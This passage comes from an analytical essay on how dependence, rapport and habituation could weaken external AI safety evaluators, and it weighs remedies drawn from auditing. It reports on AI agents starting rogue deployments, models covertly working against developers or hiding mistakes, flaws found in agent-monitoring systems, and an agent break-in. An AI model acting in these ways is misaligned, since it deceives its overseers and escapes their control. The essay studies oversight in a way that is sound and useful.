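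These rules stop a developer from buying a particular verdict. Apollo still has the ordinary problem of a company auditor, whose fee doesn't depend on her opinion either but who would like the client to hire her again.

OpenAI described how it works with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by Stan Ventures, it compensates them with money or subsidised computing, never makes this compensation depend on favourable results, and reviews drafts only to protect confidential or risky information. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (a commercial tester now called Irregular) as independent laboratories that had worked on its models.

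The closest commercial tie is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside Anthropic, and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

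The arrangement also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's stated requirements. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and should not, for example, hold its shares or receive funding from it. If Accenture audited Anthropic's accounts, their joint business would count as a self-interest threat however long the two had worked together.

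The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are state bodies, so they do not need a developer's money. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that in 2024 the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements to receive major new models from the two companies before and after release. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with both bodies as voluntary. A developer with a voluntary agreement can stop cooperating, whereas a Florida restaurant owner cannot turn the inspector away.

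### Dependence without a fee

METR and the state institutes face access dependence, which company auditors rarely do. A reviewer is access-dependent when it has a stake in keeping something other than fees that the reviewed party controls, such as access to its AI models. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to appoint another, but a developer in a voluntary arrangement can drop its evaluator without replacing it.

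METR has written openly about the effect on its own work. In February 2026 it began a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and much non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

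The companies could redact non-public information from the public report but had no right to approve the report itself. Until it approved the release of such information, any company could also have left the pilot silently, for any reason. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

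This is evidence about reporting rather than detection. METR had noticed something unflattering and decided not to publish it, much as a dependent auditor drops a proposed adjustment. A reviewer with nothing to lose would also leave out some weak or marginal claims, so the omissions may have done little harm, and METR says it stands by its conclusions. But the relationship evidently affected what METR chose to publish, and neither habituation nor friendship is needed to explain that.

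Letting developers leave a study silently could distort the public record even if METR were fearless. Suppose ten developers join and five have serious problems. If three of those five leave silently, the published report covers seven developers, two of which have serious problems. Readers would see a rate of 29% when the true rate was 50%.

The overall direction of an evaluator's incentives is harder to determine. A large audit firm can lose one client in a thousand with little harm, but METR has piloted risk assessments with only five developers, so losing one would remove a large part of what it exists to study. But METR's donors are paying for assessments they can trust, and if a disaster revealed that it had seen a serious problem and kept quiet, it could lose most of its support at once. These pressures oppose each other, as they do for auditors with important clients, and which one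 is stronger may vary from case to case.

Dependence on access also begins earlier than dependence on fees. In the quasi-rent model, an auditor acquires a stake in keeping a client after paying the cost of learning its business. An evaluator has reason to please a developer before the first engagement, because it needs an invitation. Leniency from this cause could be greatest at the start, when the evaluator has little reputation and the developer has made no public promise of access.

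METR's bargaining position seems to have improved over time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR described its work with developers as informal pilots, supported by computing credits, and said it had no formal access commitments. Some later arrangements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. By 2026 it had published an industry report that no company could veto. Better terms do not guarantee stricter judgement, but if METR had become more dependent each year, we would expect its terms to have worsened.

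### A small pool of people

Individual evaluators can have a stake in a developer's goodwill even if their employer takes no money from that developer. AI companies hire people with the same skills and pay far more. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limited its recruiting, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Moore and colleagues noted that auditors often take jobs with their clients, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day is in the same position.

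The organisations that evaluate AI systems are small. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of groups, mostly non-profits. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, apart from its leadership. Sending six people to work inside one developer uses the equivalent of more than a fifth of that staff and leaves few colleagues to replace them or check their work with fresh eyes.

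No one appears to have published a count of evaluators who have moved to or from developers. Some rules do treat such moves as a risk. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Apollo's recusal rule would cover a former employee who still held a developer's shares. Neither measure ends the friendships that people keep from previous jobs.

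### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same, with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

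Anthropic agreed on terms with METR in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

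Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. That could be a sensible way to build confidence, but it also means SecureBio is working towards a reward that Anthropic controls.

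OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Transluce, another non-profit, will assess OpenAI's own tests of its models. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

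The table compares the three agreements with the most detailed public terms.

| Evaluator | Staff and length of stay | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Only agreed topics, models and periods; only employees OpenAI has approved | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
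| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

Money plays a small part in some of these agreements. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. But the blogger thezvi relays a report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

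OpenAI keeps considerable control in other ways. Transluce employees need its approval to work there, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the agreement.

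Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This resembles an auditor's access to a company's audit committee. The evaluator can therefore complain to someone other than the people whose work it is reviewing, though still within the same organisation.

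Critics say that none of this amounts to employee-like access, and Transluce says the same of its own access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said that evaluators may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

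Limits like these can make a strict evaluator look lenient. Suppose a developer's models have 100 problems, 40 of which occur only in models the company never releases. An evaluator who detects 80% of the problems in each group, but whose contract lets her report only on released models, will publish 48. Someone comparing that number with the full 100 might conclude that she had gone easy on the developer, even though she reported everything she was allowed to.

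### More contact, and what it might do

Embedding removes some obstacles to detection, but it also puts evaluators in daily contact with the people they review. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. If five minutes of trivia could soften students' judgement in the marble experiment, a few weeks in a shared office could plausibly soften an evaluator's interpretation of an ambiguous result.

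Many of the questions evaluators face are ambiguous. When a model gives a false account of its work, the evaluator has to decide whether the model was deceiving its user or made a mistake. A researcher at the developer may have an innocent explanation that is hard to check. The laboratory evidence suggests that rapport would matter most in such cases, and much less where the records plainly show that an agent broke into a computer without permission.

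Some evaluators and developers already work together. Apollo and OpenAI have published joint research that tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and the new pilot builds on that work. Apollo therefore knows where to look for weaknesses, but it may find it awkward to report one that it missed last time. This problem is closer to the self-review threat than to friendship.

Contact with employees can also help evaluators. Von Arx pointed out that employees "help you find your blind spots", and Wilson and colleagues found that employees who knew their auditors better were more willing to report fraud to them. Apollo's terms remove much of this advantage, because if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the Apollo team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The evaluators can still grow fond of the people they are allowed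 to meet, but a worried employee whom OpenAI has not approved cannot easily speak to them in private.

Fear may keep some staff at AI companies silent. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator who hears less from staff will detect less, even if her standards have not changed.

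Anthropic compares embedding to stationing bank examiners permanently inside the largest banks. An examiner also sees the same people every day, so the two arrangements are similar in exposure and rapport, but they differ in access dependence. A bank examiner is there by law, while METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it.

The short terms at OpenAI leave little time for slow habituation, but they do not rule out a quick drop in effort. Florida's restaurant inspectors already reported fewer violations on their second visit to a restaurant. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. If Transluce then focuses on the tests that looked weak the first time, it may miss new faults in the ones that looked sound.

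### Are evaluators' standards drifting?

No published study appears to have measured whether AI evaluators become more lenient the longer they work with a developer. Relationships between evaluators and developers are also too recent to show any effect over decades. METR left its parent organisation in December 2023, and its first review of an Anthropic risk report appeared in October 2025.

Evaluators' relationships with AI developers are intense, though. By early November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year, and had separately tested Anthropic's monitoring systems and one of its new models. An audit partner reviewing annual accounts would need five years to complete as many reviews.

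Because new models follow one another quickly, an evaluator's benchmark can easily shift. In an invented example, a developer releases five models in a row, and the share of test runs in which the model hides a mistake is 40% higher each time than for the previous model. One evaluator objects only if the rate is more than 50% higher than the previous model's, and so never objects. Another objects whenever the rate exceeds a fixed limit of 2%, however small the latest increase.

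| Model | Runs with a hidden mistake | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | No previous model | Accepts |
| Second | 1.4% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Third | 2.0% (1.96%) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Fourth | 2.7% | Accepts | Objects |
| Fifth | 3.8% | Accepts | Objects |

The first evaluator never objects, although the rate has almost quadrupled. Habituation may not be the reason. If the previous model served millions of people without a disaster, that is evidence that a slightly different one is safe. Comparing a new model with the previous one becomes a mistake when the evaluator no longer asks whether the total change is acceptable, or when the developer starts using the model for something more dangerous.

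The way some reviews work could make such a mistake easier. When METR reviews an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic presents its evidence and arguments, and METR criticises them rather than building its own case. An evaluator might accept a developer's description of a risk as "very low" even if she would never have used the phrase in her own report, just as the machinery maker's partner could accept a reserve she might never have set herself.

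Evaluators can also reuse earlier work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew partly on evidence from its previous review, including the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Reusing those answers was reasonable, since repeating every question would waste time. But if METR had accepted a weak answer the first time, that answer could easily have passed into the second review unexamined, as the machinery maker's old reserve did in the audit file.

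METR has some habits that should make drift easier to notice. It published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from the model Claude Opus 4.6, each with an appendix explaining the differences between them (METR, 2026). In the review, it also judged Anthropic's redactions against four written criteria, including how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. Reviewers can still apply written criteria more loosely over time, but a later reader can check whether METR applied them in the same way.

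Evaluators are sometimes right to change their baseline. METR's website used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI systems would probably be able to do one day. In a footnote, METR now explains that it removed the item because AI systems can already do this. METR was right to update its view of what models can do, but it would be habituation to treat that ability as less dangerous simply because it had become familiar.

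A better sign of habituation would be an evaluator giving less weight to the same anomaly in each successive model, without new evidence that it is harmless. Researchers could look for this by asking readers who don't know the order of the reports to rate how seriously each one treats the anomaly. They would also need the underlying test results, because the anomaly may get less attention only because it has become rarer.

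There is some public evidence against growing leniency. METR's review of 5 November 2026, its fifth of an Anthropic risk report, examined how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. According to NPR, the findings prompted concern in the field about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. METR was by then working inside Anthropic's offices, so neither long exposure nor dependence on access had kept it from publishing an alarming report. This is only one case, and the finding was partly flattering, since a company can benefit from a reputation for very capable models.

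Security tests have produced plainer criticism. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. But both companies had let the testers in to look for weaknesses, so reporting weaknesses carried less risk to the relationship than an unwelcome verdict on whether a model was safe to use.

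Sometimes an evaluator misses things simply because there is too little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also reported that the investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Replacing the investigators would not have allowed more time for the work.

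## How should the remedy for AI evaluators depend on the cause?

Replacing a long-serving reviewer can make a review better or worse, depending on why the reviewer's scrutiny weakened. In the invented example of a company with 100 problems in its accounts, the reviewer reports 54 of them whether the cause is habituation or economic dependence.

That example left out the time a newcomer needs to learn about the company. Suppose she detects only 70 of the problems, rather than 80, because she lacks her predecessor's knowledge. Each result in the table is again the number of problems detected multiplied by the share reported.

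| Change | If habituation is the cause | If dependence is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.54 |
| New reviewer, same payer | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.675 ≈ 0.47 |
| Same reviewer, new payer | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| New reviewer and new payer | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |

If dependence is the cause, rotating reviewers weakens scrutiny further, because the new reviewer knows less and faces the same pressure. If habituation is the cause, changing who pays the reviewer doesn't help. If rapport is the cause, both remedies have the same effects as they do for habituation, provided the new reviewer has no ties of her own.

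A rule-maker who is unsure of the cause can work out how confident she needs to be. If p is the probability that the cause is habituation rather than dependence, rotation gives an expected success rate of:

0.63p + 0.47(1 − p)

Rotation beats leaving the reviewer in place only if p is above about 43%, and beats a change of payer only if p is above about 73%. Both thresholds depend heavily on how much knowledge the newcomer lacks. If she detected 80 problems, rotation would do no harm under either cause.

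AI evaluators may lose less by moving to another developer than company auditors do by changing clients, because their knowledge of a model soon goes out of date, though their knowledge of the developer's internal systems and staff lasts longer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months.

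### Which remedy acts on which cause

| Remedy | Cause it acts on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| New individuals | Habituation, and rapport with particular people | Too few qualified evaluators; a handover that passes on the old benchmark |
| Fixed written thresholds | Habituation | New behaviour that no threshold covers; models trained to pass |
| Checklists | Habituation | Box-ticking |
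| Blind second readings | Habituation, and rapport if the second reader has no ties to the developer | Evidence that gives away the earlier verdict; readers with the same blind spots |
| Separating contact from judgement | Rapport | Notes that already favour the developer; friendships across a small field |
| Pooled funding | Economic dependence | Industry control of the fund; developers that can stop paying |
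| Assignment by a third party | Economic and access dependence | Developers that can reject the chosen evaluator |
| Fixed terms that nobody can renew or cut short | Economic and access dependence | Less effort near the end; hopes of a job with the developer |
| Guaranteed access | Access dependence | Delays, narrow definitions and heavy redaction |
| A cap on one client's share of income | Economic dependence | Too few developers to spread the income across |

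A written threshold stops an evaluator's standard from shifting to match the latest model. It works best if she sets it before she sees any results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend borrowing pre-registration from science, which means recording the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to work towards a measure once it becomes a target. A developer could train its models to stay just under a published limit. Thresholds therefore need regular revision, preferably by someone other than the evaluator who applies them.

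Checklists prompt evaluators to look for things they might otherwise skip, as the handheld reminders did in Florida. But Kalkar and colleagues fear that commercial evaluation could shrink to a streamlined checklist with little scientific rigour. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to keep some loosely structured testing, because a checklist cannot include failures that nobody has seen.

In a blind second reading, someone who has not seen the earlier results judges the same evidence. This is fairly easy with records of a model's behaviour, since a colleague can remove the model's name and the original verdict. It is harder with a developer's risk report, which may refer to earlier models and reviews. Confidentiality can also prevent a second reading. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other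 projects cannot see the embedded team's work, so METR would need an agreement that gives a second reader access.

Rotating individuals is difficult in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations that specialise in evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI have only a few hundred full-time staff. But rotation can work without more people. Suppose four developers each host six evaluators, and all 24 move to the next developer once a year. Each evaluator would return to the same developer only after three years away. Moving two of the six each year instead would preserve more knowledge, and each person would stay for three years.

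Trade secrets are an obstacle to this plan. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Developers might share even less with people who are about to join a rival's embedded team.

An organisation can counter rapport by having some evaluators talk to the developer's staff and others, who have never met those staff, judge the evidence. In the marble experiment, a friendly bond made judgements more lenient only when the evidence was ambiguous, so it may be enough to send ambiguous cases to the separate judges. Employees could still confide in the evaluators they know. The judges would need original records and the developer's exact words, because an evaluator who writes in a summary that a model "got confused" has already accepted the innocent explanation.

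Separation may not be enough if everyone in the field thinks alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that many evaluators share social networks and ways of thinking with developers' employees. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, which would bring in people from outside those circles.

Professional training might help too, since Bauer found that auditors identified less with a client's position when he made them more conscious of their profession. AI evaluators do not yet have an established profession. Kalkar and colleagues propose professional codes of conduct and a credential that evaluators would have to renew periodically.

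### Fixed terms and guaranteed access

An evaluator whose fixed term can't be renewed has less to gain by pleasing the developer. She also needs protection from early dismissal. Kalkar and colleagues describe a precedent at Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. A trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one. But the trust still relies on Meta to replenish its funds.

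A drawback of rotation is that people may lose interest in work they are about to leave. In *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, Winn (2014) asked experienced American auditors to divide their time among several clients. Those facing compulsory partner rotation planned less effort in their last year with a client and shifted time to a future one. On the audit they were about to leave, they planned to spend a larger share of their time on documentation and a smaller share on reviewing the accounts. A high risk of inspection by the audit regulator offset the drop in total effort.

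Winn also expected departing auditors to propose larger corrections because they no longer had a relationship to protect, but found no difference. This does not rule out such a benefit for AI evaluators, because the auditors' firms still had a client to keep and an evaluation organisation on a non-renewable term would not. Winn's results suggest that fixed terms should come with a real chance that someone will check the final work.

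Evaluators who depend on developers for access need a different protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who probe AI models risk legal threats as well as losing access. A guarantee of access would have to specify which systems, documents and staff an evaluator can reach, and for how long. It would also need someone to settle disputes quickly. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority whose decisions would bind both sides.

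Developers would also need a reason not to withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would allow evaluators to report that they had too little evidence to conclude anything. Either rule would make it harder for a developer to avoid a bad result by quietly withdrawing from the evaluation, as METR's pilot allowed.

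Compulsory audits would solve only part of the problem. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. A developer under such a law must give some auditor access, but if it can choose which one, evaluators still have to compete for its favour. Their dependence on the developer for access would then be much more like a company auditor's ordinary dependence on a client.

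### Caps on one client's share of income

AI evaluation could adapt the exact limits that accounting places on fees. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) set the international limits, and the EU regulation on audits set the European ones. Both sets are stricter for public interest entities, which include listed companies and banks.

| Rule | When it applies | What must happen |
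|---|---|---|
| IESBA, public interest entities | The client supplies, or is likely to supply, more than 15% of the firm's total fees in each of two consecutive years | The firm decides whether a review by an outside accountant before it issues the second year's opinion would reduce the threat enough, and if so arranges one. After five consecutive years above 15%, it must stop being the auditor once it has issued the fifth opinion. |
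| IESBA, other clients | The client supplies, or is likely to supply, more than 30% in each of five consecutive years | The firm decides whether an outside review of the fifth year's audit, before that year's opinion or between it and the sixth, would reduce the threat enough, and if so arranges one. It repeats this each year the share stays above 30%. |
| EU, public interest entities | The client supplies more than 15% in each of three consecutive years | The firm tells the client's audit committee and discusses safeguards, and the committee considers an outside review. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the firm may continue, for at most two more years. |

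IESBA allows a firm to stay beyond the fifth year if there is a compelling public interest reason, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews each later audit before the firm issues its opinion. A lack of other suitable firms can count as such a reason.

The EU also limits how much other work an auditor can sell to a client. CSSF's *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the EU Regulation No 537/2014*, from Luxembourg's financial regulator, states that once an auditor has provided permitted non-audit services for three or more consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the last three years. Services that the law requires do not count. An auditor who earned an average of €1 million a year from the audit could charge at most €700,000 for these services. PANA's *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014*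 (2026) notes that some services are banned whatever their value.

A 15% limit would be hard for specialised AI evaluators to meet. An evaluator that earned equal fees from five developers would get 20% of its income from each, and would need at least seven equal clients to stay under the limit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on clients outside the small group of leading developers.

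According to ICAEW's *Fee dependency limits*, British rules also let a new audit firm exceed the 15% fee limit with some unlisted clients for up to two years, if an outsider reviews each audit before the firm issues its report. New AI evaluators could get similar relief while they build a client base.

Income caps would miss some of the strongest ties in AI. A consulting firm as large as Accenture could earn a great deal from one developer without approaching 15% of its total income. A limit on other services might not cover its joint business with Anthropic, if the money comes from the customers they share. An evaluator that takes no fees from developers would pass every income test, even if it could not work without the access they provide.

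### Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, argues that banning payment that depends on results is not enough, since auditors still want future work and access. It suggests that insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay auditors instead. It recommends none of these options yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a direct interest in how the field develops.

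Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, propose a detailed version of the fund. A law would require developers to pay into it, and an oversight body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would invite qualified evaluators to bid for each job by submitting a plan. The administrator would check their competence before comparing costs, and share out the work by rotation or competition.

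The administrator would pay evaluators as they complete agreed stages, and would never pay more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

The funding needed may be small by the industry's standards. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million.

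One objection is that evaluators would depend on the fund instead. CPA Australia, an accountants' professional body, made a similar point when it told IESBA that audit fees create a self-interest threat no matter who pays them. But dependence on the fund could improve evaluations if the fund rewards accuracy. Hiring by investors had a similar effect in Mayhew and Pike's laboratory markets. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the administrator consider reviews of an evaluator's past work when it assigns new jobs.

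This only works if someone can tell a good evaluation from a lenient one. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) notes that the rationale for private evaluators is that governments lack technical expertise. A government without that expertise may also struggle to notice when evaluators are too lenient.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American company auditors. It could pay staff more than the government does, and a government would approve its standards. It could accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. It could also test an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. But it would recruit from the same small pool as the evaluators and the developers. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting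 AI evaluators exist yet.

Weil would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators. It can also charge more when a developer's systems are hard to examine. The higher premiums would make it expensive for developers to refuse access, which could make evaluators less dependent on them for access even without a legal right of entry.

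Insurers also compete for clients, which might make them lenient, but Weil answers that an insurer loses money if it sets its price too low. He responds to the objection that nobody has enough data to price AI risks by pointing to satellite launches, which insurers covered before there was any record of losses. Insurers can charge more where the evidence is thin.

The idea is weakest for the extreme risks that many AI evaluators study. A catastrophe could cost far more than any insurer could pay, and Weil concedes that the insurer would then have no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks, he would require insurers to disclose their assessments and would make them liable for false ones. He would also keep some public oversight and make all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused.

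American lawmakers have moved faster on accrediting evaluators than on changing how they are paid. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California now has a voluntary scheme for recognising qualified evaluators, and a separate law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved organisations. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to have a licensed evaluator assess them every six months. Weil notes that developers would typically select and pay the evaluators under such schemes.

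In the White House accord they signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord's steps are voluntary.

### Four kinds of AI evaluator

Fresh staff, written thresholds and second readings can help any evaluator whose attention might fade. The remedies for dependence vary more, because evaluators depend on developers for different things.

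| Remedy | Paid tester | Unpaid evaluator reliant on access | State institute | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Takes the fee out of the developer's hands | Little effect | Little effect, since the state pays | Helps if the developer pays the team |
| Assignment by a third party | Stops the developer shopping for a lenient tester | Removes the need for an invitation | Unnecessary if the law names the institute | Stops the developer choosing its own observers |
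| Fixed terms | Secure income for the term | Secure access for the term | Secure access if the agreement is voluntary | Prevent the developer from sending the team home |
| Guaranteed access | Stops the developer from narrowing the test | Removes the main source of dependence | Turns an agreement into a right of inspection | Gives the team a right to records and staff |
| A cap on one client's share of income | Limits the loss if a client leaves | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the developer pays |

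A paid tester such as Apollo would gain most from a fund that both paid its fees and assigned its work. Without a law to create such a fund, it can look for other clients and publish the share of its income that comes from each developer. Neither step would help much if the few leading developers supplied nearly all its work.

An unpaid evaluator such as METR would gain much more from guaranteed access than from any change to fees. Evaluators cannot guarantee that access through their own rules. SecureBio, for example, refuses funding that depends on its results and keeps control of its methods and analysis. These rules are useful protections, but they don't oblige a developer to invite SecureBio back.

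A state institute could have a legal right to inspect, like Florida's restaurant inspectors. Scrutiny could still fade on repeat visits, so the institute should move its staff between developers. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, which makes this easier for it than for most evaluators. A government that wants its AI industry to grow could still defeat these protections by cutting the institute's budget or discouraging awkward findings.

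An embedded team needs a steady turnover of members, colleagues outside the building to judge ambiguous evidence, and enough people to read what the developer gives it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time just keeping up. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with rotating staff.

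### Remedies that help whatever the cause

Adding a second reviewer is safer than replacing the first. Suppose the newcomer in the invented example works alongside the long-serving reviewer, has no stake in pleasing the company and publishes her own findings. She reports 63% of the problems, and the existing reviewer reports 54%. If what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, the share that at least one of them reports is:

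1 − (0.46 × 0.37) ≈ 0.83

The result is the same whether habituation or dependence weakened the first reviewer. In practice, two people with similar training will probably miss some of the same problems. But even if the newcomer reported every problem her colleague did, the total would still rise from 54% to 63%.

A second reviewer means a second salary, and qualified people are scarce. An oversight body could reduce the expense by repeating only a random sample of evaluations, as the Indian trial did with pollution readings. Evaluators who don't know which reports will be checked have a reason to take care with all of them. The second reviewer must answer to someone other than the developer, or both reviewers may leave out the same unwelcome findings.

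Written thresholds help against economic dependence as well as habituation. If an evaluator has stated in advance that she will object above a certain rate of hidden mistakes, she cannot quietly let a higher rate pass to please the developer. Her records can also make dropped findings harder to hide. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the oversight body as well as the developer, and keeping unresolved problems visible in the record.

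They also suggest adapting a practice from forensic laboratories, where some tests are disguised as routine cases. An oversight body could slip an invented record of a model sabotaging its own safety checks into the material an evaluator reviews. A habituated evaluator might miss the record and a dependent one might see it and keep quiet, so the test would give the first a reason to look more closely and the second a reason to report it. The developer would probably have to help plant the record, and the test wouldn't work if the developer's staff warned the evaluator.
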